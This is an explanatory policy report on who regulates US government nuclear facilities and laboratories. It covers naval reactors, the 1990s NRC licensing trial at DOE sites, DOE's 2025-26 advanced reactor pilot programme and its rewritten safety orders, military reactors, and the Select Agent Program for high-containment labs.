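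The recent record consists of near misses, long shutdowns and small exposures, often after somebody had given a warning. Since the Cold War, no radiation accident at a DOE site is known to have killed a member of the public. A cluster of incidents in one year does not prove that safety is getting worse, particularly when reporters are paying more attention.

### The naval reactors programme

The Navy's reactors are evidence that self-regulation does not always lead to poor safety. They operate without even the safety board's advice, yet the programme reports more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

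The naval reactors programme is structured differently from the weapons complex. Its director is an admiral who serves for eight years, much longer than most energy secretaries, and answers to both DOE and the Navy. One headquarters controls the design of the reactors, the choice of suppliers, the training of crews and the disposal of the plant. If it accepts a weak design, it has to deal with the resulting problems for decades. Its representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters, and examiners regularly test the crews at sea. Hyman Rickover, who founded the programme and ran it until 1982, interviewed every officer who wanted to join it, and later directors have continued the practice.

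The programme also has strong reasons besides regulation to be careful. Its operators sleep a short distance from the reactor. Its ships need permission from foreign governments to enter their ports, and one serious accident could end that access. Stopping for repairs is also easier for the Navy, which can usually spare one ship, than for DOE, which has only one PF-4.

Most of the evidence for the good record comes from the programme itself, but outsiders have checked parts of it. GAO, which had spent years criticising the rest of DOE, investigated allegations about the programme's laboratories and training reactors and told Congress in 1991 that it had found no significant deficiencies. The EPA has surveyed harbours that nuclear ships use, and the NRC has reviewed some of the reactor designs, though only as an adviser.

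The Navy's nuclear record has some flaws. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought flooding was the probable cause, but the reactor had apparently shut down and the crew could not restart it in time to drive the boat to the surface. Rickover's organisation later changed the procedure so that crews could restart reactors faster. In 2007 the Navy discovered that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme for cheating on qualification exams at a training site. The Navy found and punished these offences itself, but the exam cheating had gone on for years.

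The naval record is also too short to show whether the programme is much safer than the licensed industry or no safer at all. American commercial reactors have had one major accident, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If naval reactors had the same underlying accident rate, their 7,000 reactor-years would have produced about 7,000 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 1.6 accidents on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−1.6, or about one in five. Naval reactors are also smaller and often run at low power, which makes an accident easier to control.

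The programme still deserves most of the credit it gets. Its safety record is at least as good as that of a licensed industry, so self-regulation does not inevitably lead to harm. The programme would be difficult to copy at the weapons sites, where DOE has inherited dozens of ageing buildings of different designs and contractors change every few years.

### Comparison with licensed fuel plants

The NRC-licensed facilities most similar to DOE's nuclear facilities are the plants that make reactor fuel, which also handle radioactive material in tanks, furnaces and gloveboxes. Comparing accident rates between the two groups has several problems.

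A worse safety record at DOE could simply mean that its work is harder, since its sites and the fuel plants have different hazards. Most fuel plants handle natural or slightly enriched uranium, which is far less dangerous to breathe in than plutonium. Only two, in Tennessee and Virginia, handle large amounts of highly enriched uranium, and both make fuel for the Navy. None of the fuel plants deals with old weapons or decades of uncharacterised waste.

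There are also too few plants for the accident record to show how risky they are. If each of the two plants with highly enriched uranium had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the average wait for one would be 500 years. Regulators could halve or double that risk without a noticeable change in the accident statistics.

Minor incidents are more common, but DOE and the NRC have different rules about which ones a plant must report. A high count may also mean either that a site is dangerous or that its staff report incidents honestly. GAO had the same difficulty in 2008 when it tried to judge whether DOE's fines had reduced violations.

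Two accidents at licensed plants show that a licence does not guarantee safety or openness. In January 1986 a worker died at the Sequoyah Fuels plant in Oklahoma after an overfilled cylinder of uranium hexafluoride burst. In March 2006 about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Tennessee, and the NRC concluded that the leak could have caused a criticality. The public did not hear about it for more than a year, because the NRC was withholding documents about the plant under a policy it had adopted at the request of Naval Reactors, a government customer of the plant. The NRC did its job as outside regulator, but it gave up public access to information, which is one of the five elements of oversight.

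Following the same plant before and after a change of regulator would be more informative. The uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio moved from DOE to NRC regulation in 1997, but they were also being privatized at about that time, so even there the effect of the new regulator is hard to isolate.

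## Why was outside licensing of the department's facilities tried and dropped?

In the 1990s DOE came close to giving up self-regulation. It promised to ask Congress for outside regulation and let the NRC test it at three sites, but dropped the idea in 1999, mainly because of the cost. The trial suggested that the NRC could license simple research facilities without much difficulty. It left out the weapons sites, so it did not test whether licensing would work there.

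### From a failed bill to official policy

In 1993 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, announced that DOE would seek outside regulation of its workers' safety. In February 1994 four members of the House of Representatives went further and introduced a bill to require an NRC licence for every new DOE nuclear weapons or research facility and have a presidential commission review the options for existing ones. At a hearing that March, a former NRC chairman, John Ahearne, said the NRC should regulate the defence facilities. The chairman of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board opposed the idea, and DOE asked for time to study it. The bill never left its subcommittee, according to the board's report to Congress (1998).

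O'Leary then appointed a 25-member advisory committee, co-chaired by Ahearne. In December 1995 it recommended outside regulation of essentially all aspects of safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates ordinary workplaces, would protect the workers in most cases. DOE would keep responsibility for the safety of nuclear explosives and, at least at first, for security. The committee's main reason, quoted in GAO's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998), was that the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up gave "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed".

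But much of the contamination predated the safety board and DOE's nuclear safety rules, so it was weaker evidence about the system the committee wanted to replace.

The committee could not agree whether the NRC or an enlarged safety board should be the regulator. O'Leary gave that question to a working group of 22 federal officials, most of them from DOE, and in December 1996 they chose the NRC. The NRC would start regulating most research and nuclear energy facilities within five years of a new law, and the clean-up facilities in the five years after that. Accounts differ on the weapons sites. The memo O'Leary approved put them under the NRC after ten years and merged the safety board's remaining staff into it. But the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, later said that the transfer of the weapons sites was still to be decided, after a recommendation to the President.

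DOE announced on 20 December 1996 that it would submit the necessary legislation, according to the NRC, but it never did. In June 1997 O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, agreed with Jackson to hold a two-year trial instead, at six to ten sites, none of them defence facilities. GAO saw this as a retreat, because the trial was meant to determine whether outside regulation was desirable and DOE had already said that it was. DOE called the new approach "more business-like", which was partly fair because it had adopted the earlier policy without a reliable estimate of the cost.

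### Simulated regulation at three sites

In the trial, the NRC compared each facility with the standards it would expect a licensed one to meet. It could not enforce those standards, but it would tell DOE promptly about any serious hazard. In December 1997, inspectors visited every major facility at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They checked how the laboratory trained its staff, kept track of radioactive material, measured workers' doses, handled waste and prepared for emergencies (Callan, 1997, *Status Report of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Task Force*). The trial also produced a mock licence application and a mock licence.

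The table shows the main obstacles to a licence at each site. It draws on NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), the transcript of a meeting at which NRC staff reported to the agency's commissioners.

| Facility | What it did | Main obstacle to a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, California | Research with accelerators and radioactive material | The NRC had no legal authority over accelerators |
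| Radiochemical Engineering Development Center, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Processed very heavy radioactive elements by remote handling in shielded cells | The NRC had no licensing rules for some of these elements in amounts that could start a chain reaction |
| Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel, Savannah River, South Carolina | Stored used fuel, mostly from research reactors, under water | Its system for tracking nuclear material did not meet NRC requirements |

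The NRC found no significant safety problems at any of the facilities. It concluded that it could license those at Berkeley and Oak Ridge immediately and the Savannah River basin after some changes, according to GAO's Jones (1999), in *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*. Its staff expected regulation to take about a fifth of one employee's time each year at Berkeley and three-tenths at the basin.

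OSHA found more to criticise. At Oak Ridge its inspectors recorded 75 violations and classed 54 as serious, and two needed correcting immediately. They calculated that they would have fined Oak Ridge $75,000 and Berkeley $58,000. OSHA said it would expect similar results at commercial sites of that size. The trial therefore gave better evidence that outside inspection would reduce ordinary workplace hazards than that it would prevent nuclear accidents.

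The nuclear results may have been good partly because of how DOE chose the sites. All three were volunteers, and Berkeley's managers told GAO they had been very confident of a favourable verdict. The Oak Ridge and Savannah River facilities had recently revised their safety analyses. The basin at Savannah River was due to close in about 2006, so the NRC would probably never have regulated it. The NRC's staff later said they should have used another facility.

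None of the sites had a nuclear reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, although GAO noted that such places were the reason for seeking outside regulation. DOE's defence and clean-up programmes paid for 80 per cent of its nuclear facilities. In 1995 the NRC had estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff to regulate the whole department, so the figure of one-fifth of an employee at Berkeley was little help in estimating the total.

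### Why DOE and the NRC disagreed about the results

DOE estimated that the switch would cost it $7 million to $23 million at the three sites, plus $2 million to $4 million a year for inspection-related expenses. The NRC estimated its own spending at about $2 million for the transition and less than $1 million a year for inspections. It considered DOE's estimate of DOE's costs much too high.

Much of the difference came from how each agency expected the NRC to apply its rules. DOE read them literally. It warned, for example, that costs at Berkeley could rise by another $75 million if the NRC made the laboratory dismantle two disused accelerators early. Jones found that this figure came from a 1992 report, and that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle the accelerators and now expected to spend about half as much. The NRC had also told DOE that it would probably waive any deadline.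 DOE counted $4 million for radiation alarms at Oak Ridge as another possible cost, although the NRC had said it would probably waive that requirement too.

DOE had some reason to be cautious, because a regulator that says it will probably grant a waiver may still refuse. But DOE was wrong to count the accelerator money as a cost of outside regulation, because the laboratory was going to spend it anyway.

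The agencies also made different assumptions about DOE's own safety staff. DOE assumed it would keep all its existing oversight after the NRC took over, so it counted the NRC's work as an extra cost. The NRC assumed DOE would cut back to the kind of oversight a company gives its own plants, and thought this might even save money overall. Both assumptions were predictions about what DOE would choose to do, not findings of the trial, and DOE could make its own prediction come true by keeping its oversight in place.

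The effect was largest at the Savannah River basin. DOE agreed with the NRC that the equipment and the workers' procedures there would not need to change, but in March 1999 it still expected to spend $6 million to $13 million on the transition and about $5 million a year after that. Much of the transition money would go to paperwork and to separating the basin's administration from the rest of the site. Patricia Rathbun of the NRC's task force told the commissioners that the basin would be very expensive.

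DOE could reasonably ask what an outside regulator would add if the facilities were already safe. The NRC answered that it would bring consistent rules, openness and public confidence. In her testimony to Congress, *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, Dicus (1999) added that licensing would end the conflict of interest in self-regulation and let DOE move resources from safety oversight to its main work. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and a trial at well-run volunteer sites was likely to make the safety gain look small.

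### The 1999 decision

DOE's leaders changed their minds with little new evidence. In August 1998 the Department of Energy (1998) still told the safety board that outside regulation would bring "clear benefits". In September it told GAO that it would submit legislation for single-purpose research laboratories. By then the NRC had finished its site work at all three facilities. But on 19 February 1999 the new Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, told Congress that DOE would propose no legislation. He wrote that the trial had not demonstrated many of the expected benefits and that the costs and difficulties seemed to outweigh them. DOE cancelled the remaining trials.

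NRC officials told their commissioners that the two agencies had agreed on most of a draft report about Berkeley in May 1998. They said DOE then revised it repeatedly and cut the section on benefits to a paragraph. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but Jones, who belonged to neither agency, also concluded that DOE's estimates "appear inflated and misrepresent actual conditions". In July 1999 the NRC told Congress in a separate report that its existing rules could deal with most of the issues at the three sites (NRC 1999).

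The NRC's staff was at its lowest level in 20 years, and Dicus warned that safety would not improve overall if work for DOE distracted the agency from civilian plants. Congress would also have had to settle some legal questions, such as how to insure DOE's contractors against nuclear accidents and how quickly to clean up old buildings.

### The safety board's case against licensing

The safety board's November 1998 report was mainly about the weapons sites, which the trial had left out. Its most serious objection was that licensing would cause delay. An applicant for an NRC licence may face public hearings, administrative reviews and appeals to the courts, and the board expected opponents of nuclear weapons to use all of them. The board cited a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose application had failed after several years of hearings. If the same thing happened to a weapons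 plant, the board argued, other countries might begin to doubt the American deterrent.

The Louisiana case showed that a licence could take years, and the trial did not prove that a weapons plant would get one faster. But the evidence that delay would harm national security was less direct. The official warnings that the board cited came from the government's defence in a 1997 lawsuit over the environmental review of its weapons programme. They were about interrupting that programme, not about any particular licensing system. O'Leary's plan also left at least ten years to design a faster procedure for the weapons sites before they were to change regulators.

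The objection was strongest for new plants, which could not open without a licence. Existing plants could have continued under DOE's rules until the NRC was ready, as the enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio did.

The board also argued that licensing would be far too expensive. It cited the 1996 working group's estimate that the NRC option would cost DOE between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion, including $2.7 billion to $4.3 billion in the first ten years. The lower figure assumed that DOE and its contractors would become 40 per cent more productive over a decade, as the commercial nuclear industry had. By comparison, the board had spent less than $15 million a year on average since it began.

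This comparison was misleading because the billions were what DOE might spend to satisfy a regulator, while the board's $15 million left out whatever DOE spent responding to its advice. It would be fairer to compare the board's budget with the $150 million to $200 million a year that the NRC expected to need, although the NRC would also have covered DOE's civilian facilities. Licensing would still have cost at least ten times as much, so the board was right that licensing needed to bring a considerable benefit.

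DOE's remaining objection was that the NRC would become a regulator of a regulator, because DOE would still supervise the contractors. The NRC largely agreed. NRC commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that licensing the laboratories while DOE kept all its rules and inspectors would probably be "the worst of all worlds". The solution was for the NRC to license the contractor directly and for DOE to withdraw from most safety oversight, but an outside regulator could not make DOE withdraw.

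The board also thought its advice was already working, since DOE had not rejected any of its 38 sets of recommendations. The argument was reasonable then but looks weaker after the 2019 rejection and the 2026 refusals.

In 1999 and 2000, GAO proposed a middle course between O'Leary's original promise and Richardson's refusal. It testified that moving the non-defence research laboratories to the NRC and OSHA seemed workable and that the defence facilities could follow in phases, according to its *Department of Energy Needs to Strengthen Its Independent Oversight of Nuclear Facilities* (2008). This fitted the evidence better than either alternative, because the trial supported licensing laboratories like Berkeley but no trial had been held at the weapons sites. Congress would also have had to repeal its ban on spending money on NRC licensing there.

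### DOE plants that the NRC did regulate

By 1999 the NRC was licensing, certifying or reviewing more than 20 DOE projects and activities. The largest were the enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio, which DOE owned and leased to the United States Enrichment Corporation. Congress put the plants under NRC and OSHA regulation in 1992, and the NRC certified them instead of issuing an ordinary licence.

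The change was slow and expensive. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for External Regulation of Non-Defense Science Laboratories* (2002) reports that it took four years and cost an estimated $336 million, against an original estimate of $60 million. The certification or licensing took two years and 2,300 pages of documents. Reviewers found 6,000 cases where the plants did not comply with requirements.

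DOE presented these figures as a warning, and they are the best evidence that its fears about cost were reasonable. But the 6,000 cases also support outside regulation, because DOE had regulated the plants itself until then. The strength of that argument depends on how many of the cases affected safety, which DOE does not say. The NRC was more flexible than DOE had feared. In July 1999, for instance, it gave the plants another year to finish their earthquake upgrades.

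In a smaller case, the NRC and DOE overcame several of DOE's legal objections. On 19 March 1999, a month after Richardson's letter, the NRC issued DOE a licence to store fuel debris from Three Mile Island at its Idaho site. DOE held the licence and a contractor would run the store. The NRC accepted DOE's existing environmental study instead of starting a new one, and DOE insured itself. DOE's manager in Idaho planned to keep the department's own safety staff away from the store to avoid inspecting it twice. A debris store is much simpler than a plutonium plant, but the case showed that DOE could hold an NRC licence on its own land and avoid duplicate oversight if it wanted to.

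The mixed-oxide fuel plant at Savannah River would have been a much better test. It was to turn surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors. In early 1998 DOE dropped a plan to propose NRC licensing for the plant, but later that year Congress made the NRC responsible for licensing it. The NRC authorised construction in 2005. DOE cancelled the project in 2018, when the plant was unfinished and its expected cost had more than tripled.

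The NRC was therefore able to approve the design of a large plutonium plant on a weapons site, though it never regulated one in operation. The project's failure is weak evidence about the effects of licensing. In 1999 the NRC had also been preparing to license the Hanford waste treatment plant, but that plant stayed under DOE and has also run far over budget and schedule.

### Attempts to revive the idea

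Congress returned to the question in October 2001, when it told DOE to plan for outside regulation of its ten non-defence science laboratories. GAO described DOE's position by then as "neutral". In its July 2002 plan, DOE said that outside regulation "may well be the direction that the Department should take", but proposed another study at two laboratories first.

The laboratories generally supported the change, provided that they held the licences and DOE substantially reduced its oversight. Eight of the ten thought they could get NRC licences within two years. The NRC and OSHA expected to need a combined extra $6.9 million a year once the system was running. The plan also noted that Belgium, England, France and Switzerland had already put their government-owned research sites under independent regulators and valued the results.

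A House committee called the plan "grossly inadequate" and asked GAO to look at the costs. GAO's *External Regulation Savings in Safety and Health Activities at DOE Science Laboratories* (2003) surveyed DOE's offices and the contractors about how many safety staff they would need under different arrangements. The answer depended almost entirely on DOE's own behaviour:

- If DOE held the licences and supervised its contractors as before, its annual safety and health costs would rise by $4 million to $5.2 million.
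- If the contractors held the licences and DOE followed the best industry practice, costs would fall by $7.6 million to $9.5 million.
- If DOE copied the way NASA oversees its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, costs could fall by about $41 million.

The last figure is doubtful, because the Jet Propulsion Laboratory has no accelerator and uses little radioactive material. DOE objected that none of the estimates was good enough to base a decision on. But even the middle estimate would slightly more than cover the regulators' extra $6.9 million a year, excluding the initial cost of bringing buildings up to standard. GAO's *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories* argued that much of that initial cost would be spent on meeting DOE's own standards, which the department was already supposed to meet.

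Congress ordered the NRC and OSHA to audit all ten laboratories and told DOE to report on the costs by April 2004. But the laboratories stayed under DOE, and nobody seems to have made a comparable proposal since DOE's working group decided against the idea in 2009. Government policy has moved away from outside licensing. The Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1271-2025* (2025) quotes an executive order that directs DOE to speed up its own approval of advanced reactors.

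## Can private reactors avoid the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by going through the government?

Private companies can now test new reactors without an NRC licence with DOE authorisation, and they can supply reactors to military bases with the armed forces' approval. They still need an NRC licence to run an ordinary commercial power plant. The DOE and military routes depend on exemptions that Congress wrote decades ago for the government's own work. Since 2025 the Trump administration has applied these exemptions to many more private projects.

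### The legal ground for the pilot programme

President Trump opened the DOE route on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). He told the Secretary of Energy to create a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three. The goal was for all three to reach criticality, the point at which a reactor's chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

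The order relies on the 1954 exemption for government contractors, which the U.S. Code limits to work "under contract with and for the account of" the agency, now DOE. According to *Beyond the NRC* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, DOE itself needs no licence because it is not a "person" under the Atomic Energy Act. In 1954 a contractor typically used government money to make something the government wanted, whereas a company in the pilot programme brings its own design and investors.

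The exemption does not cover the demonstration reactors that the 1974 act reserved for the NRC, including those that demonstrate a design's "suitability for commercial application" (U.S. Code, *Licensing and related regulatory functions respecting selected Administration facilities*). Trump addressed this limit with a formal finding that testing advanced reactors under DOE, without producing commercial electricity, counts as research because its purpose is to establish "fundamental technological viability". On this reading, a company may test a reactor under DOE to show that it works, but not to show that the design is suitable for commercial use.

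That distinction makes sense for an early experiment, but it is hard to maintain when the company plans to sell the same design. According to the American Public Power Association, DOE launched the programme as research, not a commercial demonstration, but also promised it would help unlock private funding and speed up later commercial licensing. ExecutiveGov reports that applicants to a follow-up programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, must show "a clear commercialization pathway beyond demonstration".

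Hogan Lovells' *How federal agencies are exercising reactor authority without the NRC*, another law firm's analysis, describes DOE's authority as narrow. Agencies and GAO have often looked at a project's actual purpose, so a reactor with a commercial purpose could fall under the NRC regardless of how DOE labels it. A president's finding can't change the statute, and a court might not accept the finding.

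### Who pays and who profits

DOE selected 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. The companies own the reactors and pay for everything from design to decommissioning. DOE was offering faster approval rather than money. At a meeting with the industry in June 2025, the DOE official Michael Goff stressed that "this is not a funding opportunity" (Brumfiel 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, NPR).

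Antares Nuclear, a Californian company founded in 2023, had raised more than $140 million in private capital before its first reactor ran. The DOE also helped by hosting the reactor test at one of its laboratories and allocating uranium for the fuel. Antares's chief executive, Jordan Bramble, said that "the goal of a reactor is to sell electricity to customers", as quoted by Patel (2026) in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*.

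The companies can't simply start selling power from their test reactors. DOE may sell electricity that an experimental reactor produces incidentally, but Hogan Lovells considers it unsettled whether a company could sell it on the government's behalf. For now, the companies mainly gain a working prototype, which helps them attract investors and prepare for a commercial licence.

This makes it hard for DOE to argue that the reactors are "for the account of" the department. In ordinary usage, a project is for the account of whoever pays its costs and receives its proceeds, which here is mostly the company. Trump's order also relies on DOE having "sufficient control" over the reactors, which is easier to argue on DOE's land than on a company's. The NRC's rule for DOE's contractors also generally requires a government site.

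### Results by December 2026

At least five reactors had reached criticality under DOE's authority by December 2026. The table is based mainly on the department's announcements.

| Reactor and company | Criticality in 2026 | Site | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | Announced 18 June | Utah, outside the national laboratories | Pilot |
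| Unity, Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Launch Pad |
| Test version of Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Pilot |
| Groves Isotope Test Reactor, Oklo | 5 August | Company site in Lockhart, Texas | Pilot |

DOE counts four reactors that reached criticality by the 4 July deadline, one more than Trump had asked for. Unity belonged to the other programme, but the pilot programme still had the required three without it. However, Trump's target was for reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's met that condition by the deadline. Oklo's was the first on private land, according to *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026).

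The achievement was also technically modest. Mark-0, Unity and Aalo's reactor ran at "zero power", meaning the chain reaction sustained itself but released almost no energy. John Wagner, the director of the Idaho laboratory, pointed out that this was neither electricity generation nor full-power operation, though every later step depends on it.

Antares plans to reuse Mark-0's fuel in its next reactor, Mark-1, which is meant to produce electricity. DOE was still reviewing Mark-1 in late October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). Deep Fission, another company in the programme, had received approval for the safety design of its underground reactor by early August (World Nuclear News, 2026, *US test reactors achieve milestones*).

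### What happens when a company wants a commercial licence

DOE's authorisation doesn't replace a commercial licence, but it can make one easier to get. In another May 2025 order, Trump told the NRC to speed up its review of designs that DOE or the military had already tested, and to look only at risks "not already addressed" by those agencies. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes an October 2025 agreement that lets NRC staff observe DOE's safety reviews and use the results. Several developers expected to begin filing applications with the NRC later in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*.

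It is sensible for the NRC to use DOE's data, because a test may reveal faults that a calculation would miss and repeating good work would be wasteful. The danger is that the NRC could also accept DOE's judgements without checking them afresh. DOE's approval of a test reactor would then affect the safety of commercial plants that DOE doesn't regulate.

How much this matters depends on what the NRC accepts as "already addressed". A zero-power test leaves most cooling questions open, because the reactor produces hardly any heat and builds up few radioactive fission products. A long run at full power would settle more, but it would also give DOE's standards, which have changed since the programme began, more influence over the eventual licence.

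### The rewritten safety orders

DOE rewrote its orders for these reactors in the second half of 2025, before it announced the wider revision of its directives. It shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. Brumfiel obtained more than a dozen of them and revealed their existence on 28 January 2026.

By NPR's count, DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original text. Seven security directives of more than 500 pages in total became a single order of 23 pages, without the detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours. A shorter order isn't necessarily a weaker one, but some of the changes were clearly substantive:

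- DOE had begun removing the ALARA requirement on radiation doses by August 2025, months before the January memo that approved ending it.
- Each critical safety system no longer had to have its own engineer, responsible for understanding how it worked.
- The radiation dose to a worker that triggers an official accident investigation went up.
- Companies no longer had to use the "best available technology" to protect water supplies from radioactive discharges.
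- An order that had prohibited most radioactive discharges into sewers outside federal ownership now said only that companies "should" avoid them.

Some of the changes may be reasonable. Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that the rule on keeping radiation doses low was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly. But she thought DOE should have opened the changes to public discussion. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had dismissed, doubted that the cuts would save time, because companies rely on detailed requirements to know how to comply.

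About a month after Brumfiel's article, DOE responded to NPR's Freedom of Information Act request by saying that the orders were on its Idaho office's website. DOE had described the earlier copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety and security standards. But according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026), those copies had "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts.

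Because these were orders rather than regulations, DOE could legally change them without public comment. The companies therefore saw the standards for their own reactors before people living near the sites did, and outside experts could comment only after DOE had begun using them.

### Faster learning or a conflict of interest?

The programme's supporters have a good argument about speed. Mark-0 was the first novel reactor design to reach criticality at the Idaho laboratory in more than 50 years. Huff said research reactors usually take at least two years to build once construction starts, but Valar's chief executive said the company's site had been empty nine months before criticality. Kincer and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the advocacy group ClearPath, stress that the programme beat a deadline many people had thought impossible to meet.

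Engineers learn things from running a reactor that they can't learn from a license application, and a small reactor on a remote site can do less damage if they are wrong. The Army's SL-1 reactor exploded at the Idaho site in January 1961, killing its three operators, but the desert around it limited the harm to the public.

Remoteness is a reason for lighter regulation at Idaho, but not at every site DOE might approve. Lockhart, for example, is only about 30 miles from Austin. The pilot programme is legally new because it extends DOE's authority to sites outside the laboratories, and the remoteness argument is weakest at those sites.

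The case against the programme is that DOE promotes the reactors it approves. Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer responsible for carrying out Trump's orders, told the companies in June 2025, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier." Each company has a "Concierge Team" to help with its application, whose members report directly to the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright. On 15 February 2026, Wright publicly promised that several reactors would be critical by 4 July. His staff were still reviewing them, and a refusal would have made the promise harder to keep.

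The old Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem. In 1956 its expert advisers warned that there was too little information to be sure that a proposed reactor in Michigan, later called Fermi 1, would be safe for the public. The commission withheld their report from its congressional oversight committee and from Michigan's governor. Its chairman attended the groundbreaking ceremony while the application was still under review, and the commission eventually granted a conditional construction permit.

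In January 2026, about 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing the 11 designs, or about four people per design. But the NRC itself was only consulting, according to NPR (2025), and DOE's nuclear energy office had asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews. The safety board can't provide outside review either, because the pilot reactors do no atomic defence work.

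The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* goes further and describes the programme as a way to get around the NRC's stricter rules. That fairly describes its effect, since speed was the main thing DOE had to offer, but it doesn't prove that any of the reactors is unsafe. Five criticalities in one summer show that DOE can approve reactors quickly, but they don't establish that its reviews were good, because a weak review of a zero-power reactor might never have visible consequences.

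### The military route

The armed forces have a separate exemption. The President can authorise the Department of Defense, through DOE, to make or acquire a reactor "for military purposes". Neither the Department of Defense nor its contractor then needs an NRC licence to use it.

This exemption is broader than DOE's in that it doesn't exclude reactors that produce useful power. According to Hogan Lovells, a reactor that DOE built to power one of its own sites would need an NRC licence, but a military reactor that powered a base would not. The military reactor could also sell some electricity to the grid if defence remained its main purpose, but it would need an NRC licence if it mainly served the public.

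The Army built and ran eight reactors, including SL-1, between 1957 and 1976, mostly to supply remote bases. For each one, the operator sent a hazards report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which reviewed it internally and gave permission without any public process.

In May 2025 Trump ordered the Defense Department to have a reactor operating at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. On 14 October 2025 the Army announced the Janus programme to build a first series of advanced reactors on its bases with DOE's help. Private companies will own and operate the reactors under Army permits. The Army will pay the companies as they reach agreed milestones, and the companies must cover any cost overruns.

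Janus fits the original idea of a government exemption better than DOE's pilot programme does, because the government pays and needs the electricity. But the Army will be both the customer and the regulator, and it has a presidential deadline to meet. It also has to arrange nuclear accident coverage for the companies, either through the Secretary of Defense or under DOE's authority, because neither DOE's nor the NRC's usual system automatically applies to Janus.

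The military doesn't have to use its exemption. Ponangi and Lutz note that the NRC already licenses a research reactor at a military medical institute and is due to license a small reactor at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. An outside regulator can therefore license a reactor that serves a defence purpose, at least if it is a power plant on a domestic base.

A company can also combine the two routes. Antares has agreements with the Air Force and the Space Force, and plans to supply its first defence and space customers in 2028. It could test a design under DOE, then sell it to the military, and might not need an NRC licence until it wanted civilian customers on Earth.

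## Who inspects the government's own high-containment laboratories?

Federal laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens must register with the Select Agent Program, with no exemption like those for DOE and military reactors. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) run the programme jointly, and it can stop a laboratory's work. Army laboratories therefore have a regulator outside the Defense Department, but CDC helps regulate its own laboratories.

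"High-containment" refers to the top two of four biological safety levels. Level 3 laboratories handle pathogens that can spread through the air or cause serious, possibly fatal infections. Level 4 laboratories handle exotic pathogens, such as Ebola virus, that are likely to be life-threatening and may have no treatment.

### How a laboratory gets and keeps its registration

A laboratory applies to CDC if it wants to work with an agent that infects people, or to USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) if the agent threatens animals or plants. For agents that threaten both people and animals, such as anthrax bacteria, it can apply to either agency. The laboratory must name a responsible official, who answers for its compliance, and write plans for security and biological safety. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to the agents.

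Inspectors visit each laboratory for every registration and renewal, and at least once in between. In 2017 the programme decided to make the visits in between unannounced. It aims to inspect level 4 laboratories every year. A simple laboratory may take one inspector a day, while a large one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks. Inspectors work through checklists, read training records and safety plans, look at the rooms and interview staff.

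The Federal Select Agent Program reports that it had 230 registered laboratories in 2024, 13 per cent of them federal, and carried out 196 inspections. Its inspectors are federal employees, so a gap in government funding slows their work. In 2025 a 43-day lapse delayed 19 of the 164 final inspection reports (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

Registration can also slow research. A laboratory that wants to add new space must first get the programme to amend its registration. Some laboratories told GAO in 2017 that amendments for major changes could take a year or more, and one lost a grant while it waited. DOE and the safety board feared this kind of delay from outside licensing.

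If a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can propose a corrective action plan, or suspend or revoke all or part of its registration. Suspension has the same effect as withdrawing a licence. The programme can also refer a case to investigators who can impose fines, or to the FBI if it suspects a crime.

From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked ten registrations, one of which belonged to a federal laboratory. If federal laboratories made up about 13 per cent of registrations in those years too, even-handed enforcement would have produced one or two federal cases. Ten cases are too few to show a bias for or against federal laboratories.

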